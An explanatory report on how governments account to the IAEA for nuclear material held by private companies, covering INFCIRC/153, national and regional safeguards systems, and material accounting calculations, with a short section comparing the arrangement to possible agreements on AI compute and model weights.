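# How governments account to the IAEA for privately run nuclear facilities, and whether the arrangement could work for AI companies

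## Why governments answer for nuclear material that companies hold

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to check that nuclear material declared as peaceful does not go into weapons. They operate in 192 states, according to *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an article by an IAEA safeguards evaluator. The IAEA makes its safeguards agreements with governments, but in many countries private utilities and fuel companies own and run the plants that hold the material. Those governments have to account to the IAEA for what the companies do with uranium and plutonium that government officials may never handle.

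### The treaty and the agency

The promise comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as the IAEA explains in its outline of the legal framework. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They undertake not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and can expect help with the technology. Only these members must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and their industries resented this inequality from the start.

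The IAEA is older than the treaty. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and 81 nations approved its statute in October 1956. Fischer, an official who helped negotiate the statute, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the agency's early safeguards mainly covered single plants or supplies of fuel. A country that imported a reactor might accept inspectors only at that reactor. After France became a nuclear power in 1960 and China in 1964, these limited safeguards looked clearly inadequate, and support grew for commitments that would cover a country's entire nuclear industry.

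Inspectors look for diversion, meaning the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make weapons or other explosive devices, or "for purposes unknown". Because that last phrase is in the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove intent. The agreement's objective is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in a timely way, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of a material from which the making of one explosive device cannot be ruled out.

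Not every military use of nuclear material counts as diversion. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives, but a state may take material out of safeguards for another military purpose, such as submarine reactors, if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia is consulting the agency about such an arrangement for its naval programme (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

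### One shipment and three levels of responsibility

Suppose a private company in a non-nuclear-weapon state makes fuel for power reactors and has bought low-enriched uranium from a supplier in another non-nuclear-weapon state. Well before the delivery, the company described its plant to its government, which gave the IAEA the details that matter for safeguards. For accounting purposes, the plant consists of one or more material balance areas, which are defined parts of the facility where the company measures and records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays.

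Full safeguards procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they exclude ore but apply to this delivery as soon as it enters the country. The exporting government notifies the IAEA after the two firms have signed their contract. The model agreement uses this order to protect commercial interests. Responsibility for the uranium then passes from one government to the other at an agreed point on the journey. The companies may transfer title at a different time, which makes no difference to the IAEA.

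When uranium arrives at a facility, the operator (the company that runs the facility) weighs and samples it, compares the results with the shipper's figures and records the receipt in its books. A well-run company would do most of this anyway, for cost and safety reasons.

The company next sends its figures to the state authority, the public body that deals with the IAEA, and the authority reports the change in inventory to the agency. The model agreement requires each state to maintain a system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (the state system), which covers everything from the plant's measurements to the national reports. Some governments delegate much of this work to the companies themselves. The state remains answerable to the agency however it divides the tasks, according to the IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, a Bulletin article from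 the 1970s.

IAEA inspectors form the third level, comparing the state's reports with the company's books and taking their own measurements. For each material balance area, the agency then calculates the material unaccounted for, which is the difference between the amount recorded in the books and the amount found in a physical inventory, and gives the margin of error. The whole system depends on the operator's data because, as the IAEA noted in 1977, the agency can verify only data that someone has generated and transmitted.

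If the figures do not add up, the agency takes the matter to the government. Its Board of Governors, a rotating group of member states, can call on the state to act without delay, and can report the state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The company answers to its own government under licensing conditions and national law.

The two layers of checking also guard against diversion by different parties. A group of experts who met in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that a state system is directed against diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the country. The IAEA has to consider that the government itself may be diverting material, perhaps with the company's help, so it cannot rely on a national regulator's word alone, however competent the regulator is.

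### How industry's fears shaped the model agreement

The treaty required non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but left the terms to later agreements with the IAEA. In April 1970 the Board set up a committee to work out those terms, and the result was INFCIRC/153. Nearly 50 states took part in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971 and settled every difficult point without a vote, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *ready for negotiation* (1971).

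Industrial countries had considerable leverage in the negotiations. In *safeguards*, a set of personal accounts by five negotiators, West Germany's representative in Vienna recalled that several states with large nuclear programmes had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had seen a satisfactory safeguards agreement (Ungerer, 1971). By March 1971, 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the treaty and another 33 had only signed it. Without the industrial states among those 33, the treaty would have bound mostly countries with little nuclear material to inspect.

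Their companies worried that safeguards would cost money, expose proprietary technology to industrial espionage and endanger the confidentiality of contracts, according to a later IAEA article. Competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face none of these problems. West Germany, Japan and Italy felt this disadvantage strongly. Some diplomats thought the espionage issue had faded even before the treaty was finished. The Australian *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* records that one ambassador who said so was flatly contradicted, with the reply that German industry still regarded espionage as a major concern in fuel fabrication and processing. President Johnson had tried to answer the complaint of unequal treatment in December 1967 by offering to put American civilian facilities under safeguards too.

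The committee responded mainly by building the international checks on top of national accounts. One participant, Ryukichi Imai, worked for the Japan Atomic Power Company, a private firm. In the same collection as Ungerer, he argued that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter", and should rely heavily on the findings of national systems instead of watching everyone closely. He wanted to divide the fuel cycle into basic blocks, so that safeguards could leave a company's normal work and proprietary knowledge inside each block undisturbed.

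Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another contributor, gave a more practical reason. If the IAEA ran the basic bookkeeping itself, it would need far more staff than it had and would have to intrude further into plants than anyone wanted. But he also insisted that any judgement that no diversion has occurred must in the end rest on objective evidence, not on information from the inspected party. The model agreement therefore requires the IAEA to make full use of the state system and also to verify that system's findings by independent measurement.

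European politics, as well as the companies, shaped this design. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, already ran its own inspections, and its members without nuclear weapons wanted the IAEA to treat these as equal to its own. Countries outside Euratom, including Japan, wanted terms no worse than its members would get. Giving every state an accounting system for the IAEA to verify partly satisfied both groups, and Ungerer noted that it also saved the agency money.

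The model agreement also gives industry more specific protections. It limits the information a state must hand over to the minimum needed for safeguards, requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, and lets a state object to individual inspectors. It restricts routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and caps the number of days inspectors may spend on them.

All five negotiators praised the outcome, which is unsurprising because they were writing in the IAEA's own magazine within months of finishing the negotiations. In the most candid account, Imai wrote that on several occasions delegates did not share the same understanding of what they had just agreed to put in the document, and that much was left to later, more detailed arrangements with each state. Companies also remained wary. In 1977 the IAEA reported that nearly all the major industrial countries objected to long training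 visits at their facilities, because a visitor who stayed for months would learn too much of commercial value.

### Three kinds of agreement

INFCIRC/153 is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. There are two other kinds of safeguards agreement. The figures below come from the IAEA and cover 2024, when it applied safeguards for 190 states.

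| Agreement | States in 2024 | Material under safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 | All nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | 5 (the nuclear-weapon states) | Material in facilities that the state has offered and the IAEA has selected |
| Item-specific | 3 (India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT) | Only the material, facilities and other items that the agreement specifies |

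Whether a company's plant comes under safeguards depends more on the country it is in than on what kind of plant it is. A commercial fuel plant in Japan comes under safeguards automatically. An identical plant in the United States does so only if the government has offered it and the IAEA has chosen it, and one in India only if an agreement names it. Voluntary offers can still bring significant material under safeguards. The IAEA's *Legally bound* notes that the agency applies safeguards to large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom.

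A state may add an Additional Protocol to any of these agreements, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activities. Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA normally confirms only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. With a protocol in force, it can also conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, though the evaluation often takes years. The EU (2026) told the Board that, for 2025, the IAEA had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others.

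### The size of the system

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA reported for 2024 that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep growing. That year it made more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

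That averages little more than two verifications per site per year. The number varies widely, since the 1971 rules allow roughly one inspection a year at a small research reactor and a continuous presence at a large plant that handles plutonium. Still, at most sites, only the operator's own staff count the material for most of the year.

An agreement also does not guarantee that the IAEA will get the information it needs. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement remained in force throughout 2025, but Iran did not cooperate. As a result, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for that year about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, including highly enriched uranium.

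### The same gap in AI

As with nuclear material, only states can conclude treaties on artificial intelligence, but companies train the most capable models and own most of the specialised chips. The most important things these companies hold are compute and weights. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, or the number of calculations done with it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file. A government that signed an agreement on AI would be making promises about both, much as West Germany and Japan did about their companies' uranium. Chips are physical objects that an inspector could count. Weights are harder to account for because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

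## How a government's promise becomes binding on a company

The government, not the company, signs the safeguards agreement that covers a company's nuclear fuel plant. In most countries, the signature alone gives nobody the right to enter the plant or read the company's records. The government has to create that right through domestic laws, regulations and licence conditions, under which named people in the company weigh uranium and fill in forms.

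### Why private ownership is no defence

The first two paragraphs of the IAEA's model agreement, INFCIRC/153, define what the state's promise covers. In paragraph 1 the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to see that safeguards cover all of it. Coverage depends on where an activity takes place, whose law governs it or who controls it, and neither paragraph mentions ownership. If a foreign utility owns a reactor, the country where the reactor stands still has to account for the fuel. It must do so wherever the uranium came from, because the IAEA keeps a single inventory for each state.

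A government therefore cannot excuse missing uranium by saying that it belonged to a private firm. It also cannot say that its own laws gave it no power over the firm, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from using domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. Once the government has legislated, the company cannot avoid responsibility by saying that someone else owns the material. Nuclear laws, like firearms laws, generally attach duties to holding or using the material, so a company that stores fuel for a customer has to account for it as an owner would.

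An agreement on AI would need similar wording. One company may own a data centre, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may train its model there. If a government's promise depended on ownership, governments would argue over which of them was responsible.

The model agreement also requires each state to maintain a state system (paragraph 7) and to take whatever steps inspectors need to do their work effectively (paragraph 9). Neither paragraph prescribes a method, but officials cannot report what a private plant contains unless they can demand figures from it, and they cannot promise entry unless they can order the owner to let inspectors in. The required elements of a state system, listed in paragraph 32, include measurements of everything that a plant receives, produces, ships, loses or keeps in stock, estimates of the error in those measurements, physical inventories, and procedures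 for dealing with differences between a shipper's figures and a receiver's. Most of this work takes place on the company's premises and uses the company's instruments.

The state and the IAEA then negotiate subsidiary arrangements, which are technical documents on how the agreement's procedures apply, with an attachment for each facility. They should try to bring these into force within 90 days of the agreement taking effect. The attachment determines much of a company's daily safeguards work, but the company is not a party to it. The company also cannot take a dispute to the IAEA's Board or the agreement's three-member arbitration tribunal, and must rely on its government to do so.

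The state and the IAEA each pay their own costs. The IAEA also pays for any extra measurements its inspectors request, but it refunds a company's other extraordinary expenses only if they result from a specific IAEA request and it agreed beforehand to pay. A company that wants compensation for the ordinary cost of safeguards has to ask its own government.

### From parliament to the licence

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018), which has no legal force, describes a typical national legal hierarchy. The constitution is at the top, followed by acts of parliament, government decrees, ministerial regulations, licences and guidance documents, which are usually not binding.

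Safeguards duties appear at several of these levels because each does a different job. An act of parliament can set up the state authority, forbid activities that would break the agreement and provide for enforcement, but it is slow to change. Regulations set detailed rules for everyone, and a licence adapts those rules to one company. In some countries a ratified treaty automatically becomes national law, but the guide advises even these governments to write specific regulations. This makes sense because an agreement that addresses "the State" throughout does not specify which form a plant manager must send, or by which day.

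Badly drafted definitions can leave gaps in what a government can regulate. One country's act allowed officials to regulate only "nuclear activities". When the government prepared to join the Additional Protocol, it had to widen that definition, and it wrote another law to give inspectors access to all the locations it would have to declare. Regulations can also apply to organisations that hold no nuclear licence, such as a university that does fuel-cycle research without any uranium, or a factory that makes parts for enrichment plants.

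A licence gives officials the most direct control over a company, because they can refuse, amend or revoke it. Licences can also cover more than nuclear material. In one of the guide's examples, permits cover nuclear material, equipment and the possession of sensitive nuclear technology, and a separate authorisation covers communicating information about that technology.

### What the model regulation requires

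The guide's first annex is a model regulation of 29 articles for governments to adapt. It applies to any person or entity that possesses, produces, handles or uses nuclear material, so ownership again makes no difference. Article 4 requires a licence to receive, take responsibility for, transfer, import or export nuclear material, or to operate a facility. Under Article 5, applicants must describe the material, their accounting system and the qualifications of the people who will run it. A licensed company must obey both the regulation and any conditions in the licence.

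The table sets some of the state's duties under INFCIRC/153 beside the duties that the model regulation places on companies.

| What the state owes the IAEA | What the company owes the state authority |
|---|---|
| A system that accounts for and controls all material under safeguards | A licence before it takes possession, and a qualified person in charge of accounting |
| Records for each material balance area, kept for at least five years | The same records, kept for at least five years in English and the national language |
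| Reports of inventory changes within 30 days after the end of the month | Reports of receipts within 5 days, and of shipments by the end of the next working day |
| A material balance report within 30 days after a physical inventory | The same report within 10 days after the inventory starts |
| A special report "without delay" if material may be missing beyond agreed limits | Notice within 2 hours of discovering a loss or theft, and a written report within 14 days |
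| Conditions in which inspectors can work effectively | Access and assistance for IAEA inspectors when the authority gives notice |

The company's deadlines are shorter than the state's, which gives officials time to find mistakes before the figures go to Vienna. A company has 15 days from the start of an inventory to reconcile its books with what it has found, but its material balance report is due after 10, so it may have to report a discrepancy before explaining it. INFCIRC/153 lets states correct such reports later.

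Several articles restrict what a company may do with its own plant. It needs written authorisation before it changes any procedure that might affect nuclear accounting, dilutes material beyond recovery, or moves nuclear material into or out of the facility. It also may not touch a seal or camera installed by the authority or the IAEA except in a safety emergency, which it must report within two hours.

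Article 25 allows the national authority to inspect any facility, any licensee's premises and any other location it considers necessary. It also requires a company to admit and help IAEA inspectors once the authority notifies it. The inspectors do not have to prove that they have legal power over the company, because the instruction comes from an authority that can withdraw the company's licence.

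The model leaves two important matters to other laws. It contains no article on penalties, so a government that copied only this text would have little means of enforcing the rules. Its article on confidential information binds licensees and others subject to the regulation, but does not oblige the national authority to protect what companies tell it. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets, but a company worried about its own country's officials would need protection under another national law.

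The last step is often a document that the company writes itself, which turns the government's promise to the IAEA into instructions for particular employees. In one of the guide's case studies, each operator has to prepare a nuclear material manual that names the responsible staff and describes how they record deliveries, take inventories, report and prepare for inspections. A nuclear facility has to submit the manual for approval at least three months before it starts operating. Officials check whether the manual covers every duty and whether a company that followed it would comply. After approving it, they check that staff follow it.

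### What the state authority does

The state authority's main tasks are to license companies, collect their reports, check the figures, inspect plants, make companies fix problems and forward the results to the IAEA. The IAEA's guide recommends giving all safeguards work to one body. In countries with nuclear plants, that body is often a unit inside the regulator that also handles safety and security.

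Licensing begins before the company has any nuclear material. Officials review the application, send it back if it is incomplete, and may consult other regulators before deciding. They check whether the applicant can account for its material and whether the responsible staff have enough authority inside the company to do so. Staff need that authority because they cannot guarantee accurate records if they cannot stop a shipment.

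Once the plant is running, the operator keeps more detailed records than it sends to the authority, and the authority keeps more than it sends to the IAEA. The authority is responsible for the quality of what it forwards, so it has to check the information first. For example, if a shipper and a receiver in the same country disagree about a quantity, under the model regulation they ask the authority to make its own measurement, and that result settles the accounts.

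National inspectors have a broader task than IAEA inspectors because they check compliance with every relevant law and licence condition, including those unrelated to the safeguards agreement. According to the guide, the state must report their findings to the IAEA only when nuclear material may be missing. Late paperwork or an unqualified accountant normally remains a domestic matter. Authorities also carry out audits, which examine whether a whole process works and can trace why a plant keeps sending bad data.

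When officials find a violation, the guide advises them to start with a written notice and escalate through formal requests, orders and closer scrutiny to restrictions on the licence, fines and prosecution. A serious violation can bring immediate suspension. Suspending a nuclear licence is more complicated than suspending most others because the nuclear material is still there, so the authority has to keep it under control and may need to move it elsewhere. The guide also recommends a power to seek warrants against people who hold no licence, since officials otherwise have the least leverage over them.

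### Europe: rules that bind companies directly

In the European Union, a regional body does much of this work, and its rules bind companies without a national law. The current rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), apply to "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates an installation for nuclear material. The regulation entered into force on 6 July 2025 and repealed the 2005 regulation, although the old reporting forms remain in use until October 2028.

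An operator must declare its plant's technical characteristics to the Commission at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. For all but the smallest installations, it must also send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options, when changes to accommodate cameras or measuring points are still cheap. After consulting the operator and the member state, the Commission issues a decision addressed to the operator that sets the material balance areas, the records, the frequency of inventories and the surveillance measures. The member state receives a copy of the notification.

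From then on the operator normally reports to the Commission every month, and the Commission may pass the data to the IAEA. If someone outside the EU controls the installation, its local management has to fulfil all these duties. Without this rule, deciding who is responsible would require a good deal of law about parent companies and subsidiaries.

The Commission also has its own enforcement powers. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), its inspectors have access at all times to all places, data and people that deal with material under safeguards. It can impose sanctions directly on a company, ranging from a warning, through the loss of financial or technical assistance, to the removal of the company's nuclear material. Euratom has also gone further than most countries on ownership. Under the treaty, enriched uranium and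 plutonium formally belong to the Community, and companies have the right to use and consume them.

Like Euratom, the 26 member states without nuclear weapons are parties to the safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each names a representative for each of its nuclear sites and remains responsible for the accuracy of declarations about buildings on those sites that contain no nuclear material. France, the only member state with nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement. The European Commission's regulation exempts installations and material that France has assigned to defence.

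A company's home government cannot weaken direct rules while writing them into national law, but such rules are slow to change. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 regulation had gradually become less effective, mostly because nuclear and information technology had changed, according to a notice from the European Commission (2025). The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, the Council approved it in February 2025, and the last of the new forms will not apply until 2028. Operators continue to follow guidelines from 2005 until the Commission updates them, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

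### Japan: a regulator and a designated body

In Japan, national law imposes the duties on companies. A single regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, makes the rules, receives reports from companies and can order them to act. The law lets it designate a specialist body to do some of the routine work, and it has chosen the Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-profit foundation. The centre processes the accounting data, carries out national safeguards inspections and analyses samples.

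This suits a country with many plants and a large stock of plutonium. Statistics, sampling and nuclear chemistry take years to learn, and a foundation can keep specialists in the same job after government officials would have moved on. Delegation also gives the regulator another body to oversee. The regulator has to know enough to judge the centre's work, because the Japanese government, not the centre, answers to the IAEA.

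Japan has also moved safeguards to a different regulator. Until 2013 the science ministry handled them while supervising the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a major operator that runs research reactors and other nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan set up after the Fukushima accident, then took over safeguards, so the same ministry no longer both promotes the agency's research and checks its plutonium.

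### Argentina and Brazil: neighbours as inspectors

For years, Argentina and Brazil had both run nuclear programmes that were partly outside international safeguards, and each had reason to wonder what the other was doing. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that they did. That December they signed a safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, years before either country joined the NPT.

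The national authorities still license operators, collect their records and pass them to ABACC. Unusually, Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check facilities in each other's countries. Many of them work for nuclear organisations at home and join ABACC's inspections when it calls on them.

This partly solves a problem that a purely national system cannot, which is that a national authority may have to inspect its own facilities. Brazil's nuclear commission was the national authority for decades while it also ran research reactors, and the country did not pass a law to create a separate regulator until 2021. An inspector from Argentina had no stake in those reactors and some reason to inspect them closely. The arrangement is weaker where the two governments have the same interest, for instance in keeping the details of their enrichment technology from outsiders. It also offers limited evidence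 about private companies, since state-owned companies and institutes run most of the facilities involved.

### How the IAEA uses national findings

Whichever design a country chooses, the IAEA must use the findings of that country's national or regional system, but must also verify them. Under INFCIRC/153, the quality of that system can affect how often inspectors come.

The agreement first sets a limit on routine inspections. For a reactor, the limit is 50 inspector-days a year, which is one sixth of a 300-day "man-year". For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, it is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, an effective kilogram is a kilogram, so a plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium could receive up to 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days a year. The limit for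 these plants is never less than 450 days if E is above five. A facility whose stock and annual throughput are both five effective kilograms or less may receive no more than one routine inspection a year.

Below the ceiling, the IAEA decides how much inspection a plant needs, using the criteria in paragraph 81. Several concern the state's accounting and control system: how many of the required measures the state has put in place, how promptly it reports, whether its reports agree with the IAEA's own measurements, how much material is unaccounted for, and how far operators are "functionally independent" of the system.

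If one office keeps a plant's books and also prepares the government's reports, an IAEA inspector who compares the two will find that they agree, but this is no evidence that the figures are right because both come from the same people. If a separate authority has questioned the company's figures, measured some of the material itself and reported the same total, a mistake or a lie would have had to get past two organisations. The IAEA then has better grounds for sending fewer inspectors, so a competent and independent national authority may also save companies days of disruption.

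The IAEA still has to carry out some inspections itself, because the government and a company could be colluding. Its inspectors may watch staff take samples, request duplicates, check instrument calibration, and use their own equipment.

### Where the design is weak

Many state authorities are small. The IAEA's guide includes a survey of five in unnamed countries. Each had two to five people working on safeguards, who spent on average only about 20% to 60% of their time on that work. That equals about three full-time posts in the largest authority and less than half a post in the smallest.

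The largest authority in the survey had to deal with about 7,000 lines of inventory changes a year and more than 21,000 batches of material at facilities. Three of its five staff had less than two years' experience. Judging by the survey's figures, IAEA inspectors made eight inventory checks and about 50 shorter inspections in its country each year, while the authority inspected six facilities and nine smaller sites. Five countries are too few to represent every country, and Japan and Euratom have far greater resources. But an authority of this size can do little more than check that reports arrive on time and add up, and it could hardly re-measure the contents of a fuel plant.

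Such an authority depends heavily on what companies tell it, and even a large one does to some extent. In 2000 the operator of the Millstone power plant in the United States checked its own records and found that two spent fuel rods were not where the records placed them. The regulator then inspected 73 sites and found accounting violations at about three quarters of them. It was a strong regulator, but it had accepted records from many companies without noticing that they had the same gap. The problems involved loose rods, fragments and instruments, not complete fuel assemblies, and the industry's 1974 accounting standard did not cover damaged fuel that operators had taken apart.

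A government may not want to find fault with its own industry, and this is the hardest weakness to repair. The government may own part of the company, rely on it for electricity or hope to export its technology. INFCIRC/153 also makes the government the company's advocate, with the right to object to a particular inspector, send officials to accompany inspections and ask for consultations if it thinks the IAEA is concentrating unduly on certain facilities. These rights protect companies from unreasonable treatment, but the government that holds them has also promised to expose any diversion.

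The guide's remedies are mostly institutional. It recommends that the authority be separate from the operators it regulates, have a secure budget, and rank high enough in government to resist pressure. In one of its examples, a government moved the authority from the ministry of trade and energy to the environment ministry because the trade and energy ministry had ties to the nuclear industry. In another, the authority's head answers to parliament and cannot be dismissed by the government.

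Complete separation is difficult because much of the expertise is in the industry. The guide suggests recruiting from nuclear companies and involving operators when officials write guidance. It also describes authorities funded partly by fees from the companies they license. Fees can protect a regulator from a hostile finance ministry, but they bring in less money for oversight if the industry shrinks.

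INFCIRC/153 does not oblige a state to make its authority independent of the operators. Under paragraph 81, a state whose operators and officials are too close can expect more inspections, but only up to the ceiling on inspections. The IAEA also offers advisory missions, known as ISSAS, but only at a government's request. Experts review the country's laws, authority and accounting system, spending about a week preparing with national officials and returning a couple of months later for another week. The IAEA then sends the government a report recommending improvements.

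## What the company measures, records and reports

The figures that officials and inspectors check start with measurements by company employees, who weigh cylinders and sample tanks. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the job to financial accounting and stock control. Like them, it involves ledgers, opening and closing balances, and a periodic count. But while a bank can know its balance exactly, a company that processes hundreds of tonnes of uranium powder knows its stock only within a margin of error. At a large plant, that margin can be bigger than the amount needed to make a bomb.

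### Dividing the plant into accounts

A company keeps a separate account for each material balance area. A fuel plant might have one area for incoming uranium, another for the production lines and a third for finished fuel.

The IAEA sets each area's boundaries using design information that the state supplies. Under its model agreement, the size of an area should depend on how accurately staff can determine its material balance. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but each extra boundary adds a place where staff must measure material. Walls and locked doors help by limiting the routes by which material could leave without being weighed. A state can also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. The accounts then depend on what enters and leaves that step, much as Imai proposed in 1971.

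Inside each area, the company measures nuclear material at key measurement points, where the material is in a form that staff can measure. These points include entrances, exits, stores and the places where waste leaves the process.

### From the scale to the ledger

The basic unit of the accounts is the batch, a portion of material described by a single set of measurements or specifications. A batch can be one cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas, or twenty drums of identical powder.

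Suppose a drum holds 100 kg of uranium oxide powder. Staff weigh the powder and send a sample to a laboratory, which finds that 87.5% of it is uranium and that 4% of the uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The company then records 87,500 grams of uranium and 3,500 grams of U-235 in its ledger. Any error in the weight or in either percentage makes the entry less accurate, as does any difference between the sample and the rest of the drum.

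These accounting records must identify every batch and preserve the raw data behind each figure. They give the book inventory, which is the last physical count plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. If staff find a mistake, their correction must identify the original entry.

The company also keeps operating records, which show how it arrived at the accounting figures. They include calibrations of tanks and instruments, estimates of measurement error, the steps staff took during each inventory, and what they did to find the cause of any accidental loss. If a scale has been reading low since March, these records show which ledger entries need correcting. At a reactor, they also include the heat produced and the position of each fuel element, which the operator uses to calculate how much uranium the reactor has consumed and how much plutonium it has made.

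### The stocktake and the three reports

A company that processes nuclear material takes a physical inventory about once a year. Staff empty the equipment as far as they can, put the material into containers, and weigh, sample and list it. At a large plant, the preparation, cleaning, measuring and reconciling take about a week, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014). The closing inventory then becomes the opening inventory for the next period.

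The company's records feed three reports, which the state sends to the IAEA for each material balance area.

| Report | What it contains | Deadline for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Each receipt, shipment, loss, discard or other change, batch by batch, with notes explaining it | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch found in the stocktake, with its identity, weight and composition | Goes with the material balance report |
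| Material balance report | Opening inventory, increases, decreases, book total, closing inventory and material unaccounted for | 30 days after the physical inventory |

If uranium arrives on 3 March, the IAEA may not receive the report until after the end of April. These deadlines suit an annual audit better than prompt detection of theft.

The material balance report has a separate line for differences between the amounts that shippers and receivers record. If the supplier recorded 100 kg in a drum and the fuel plant measures 95 kg, the 5 kg difference appears on that line rather than among the fuel plant's own unexplained losses. The IAEA also matches each area's shipments against the receipts that other areas report. Every six months, it sends the state a statement of what the books should contain.

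### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Staff at a power reactor account for fuel mostly by counting it. The fuel arrives in assemblies that they can identify individually and count without opening. If the books list 200 assemblies and staff find 199, they have either made a mistake or lost an assembly. According to the IAEA's current safeguards glossary, published in 2022, material unaccounted for should be zero in an area like this.

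A correct count still does not prove that every assembly contains what the label says, since someone could have substituted a dummy. Inspectors can check a random sample, and the glossary gives a formula for its size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to falsify. Suppose a store holds 200 fresh assemblies, each containing 18 kg of U-235, and inspectors want to detect the removal of 75 kg. The diverter would have to falsify at least five assemblies. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one of these, inspectors need to check 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)), or 74 assemblies. This assumes they recognise a dummy when they test it. If the diverter removed a little from many assemblies instead, inspectors would need more precise measurements.

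Powders, gases and liquids are harder to account for because staff have to estimate the quantity from weights, volumes and samples. Some material also settles in pipes, clings to filters or leaves in waste. Some material unaccounted for is therefore normal in these "bulk" areas, and a bulk plant that reported exactly zero every year would deserve a closer look. The figure can also be negative, when staff find more material than the records show.

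CNIC's *Data*, a compilation by a Japanese citizens' group, shows that 1.0 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at one type of Japanese facility in 2004. It also lists 5.9 kg transferred to retained waste, 4.3 kg recovered from it and 1.6 kg lost through radioactive decay. An audit published in February 2005 listed 29.6 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for at Sellafield, the British reprocessing site. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) records the operator's reply that the figure did not mean any plutonium had left its plants.

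### A worked example at a fuel plant

Material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF, comes from one subtraction:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

For example, a private plant that makes fuel from uranium enriched to 4% might start the year with 120,000 kg of uranium, receive 400,000 kg and ship 395,000 kg, including measured waste. Its books would then show 125,000 kg remaining, but staff might find 124,700 kg in the stocktake.

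120,000 + 400,000 − 395,000 − 124,700 = 300 kg of uranium

At 4% enrichment, the missing 300 kg of uranium contain 12 kg of U-235. Whether that is a concern depends on how accurately the plant measures its uranium. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3% (one standard deviation) for closing a balance at a uranium fuel plant. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the true value. For a throughput of 400,000 kg, one standard deviation is 1,200 kg of uranium, or 48 kg of U-235.

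The plant's gap is a quarter of that. Even if nothing had gone missing, measurement errors would produce a surplus or shortage of at least 300 kg in about four years out of five.

But a small gap does not prove that nothing was removed. The significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of U-235, the amount in 1,875 kg of this plant's uranium. If someone had removed that much uranium, there would still be about a one in ten chance that errors in the other direction would leave a gap of 300 kg or less.

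### Why a detectable loss is so large

The IAEA must decide how large a shortage to investigate. If it treated every shortage as suspicious, it would raise false alarms about half the time at plants that had lost no material. A traditional standard allows a false alarm in 5% of cases and requires a 95% chance of detecting a real loss.

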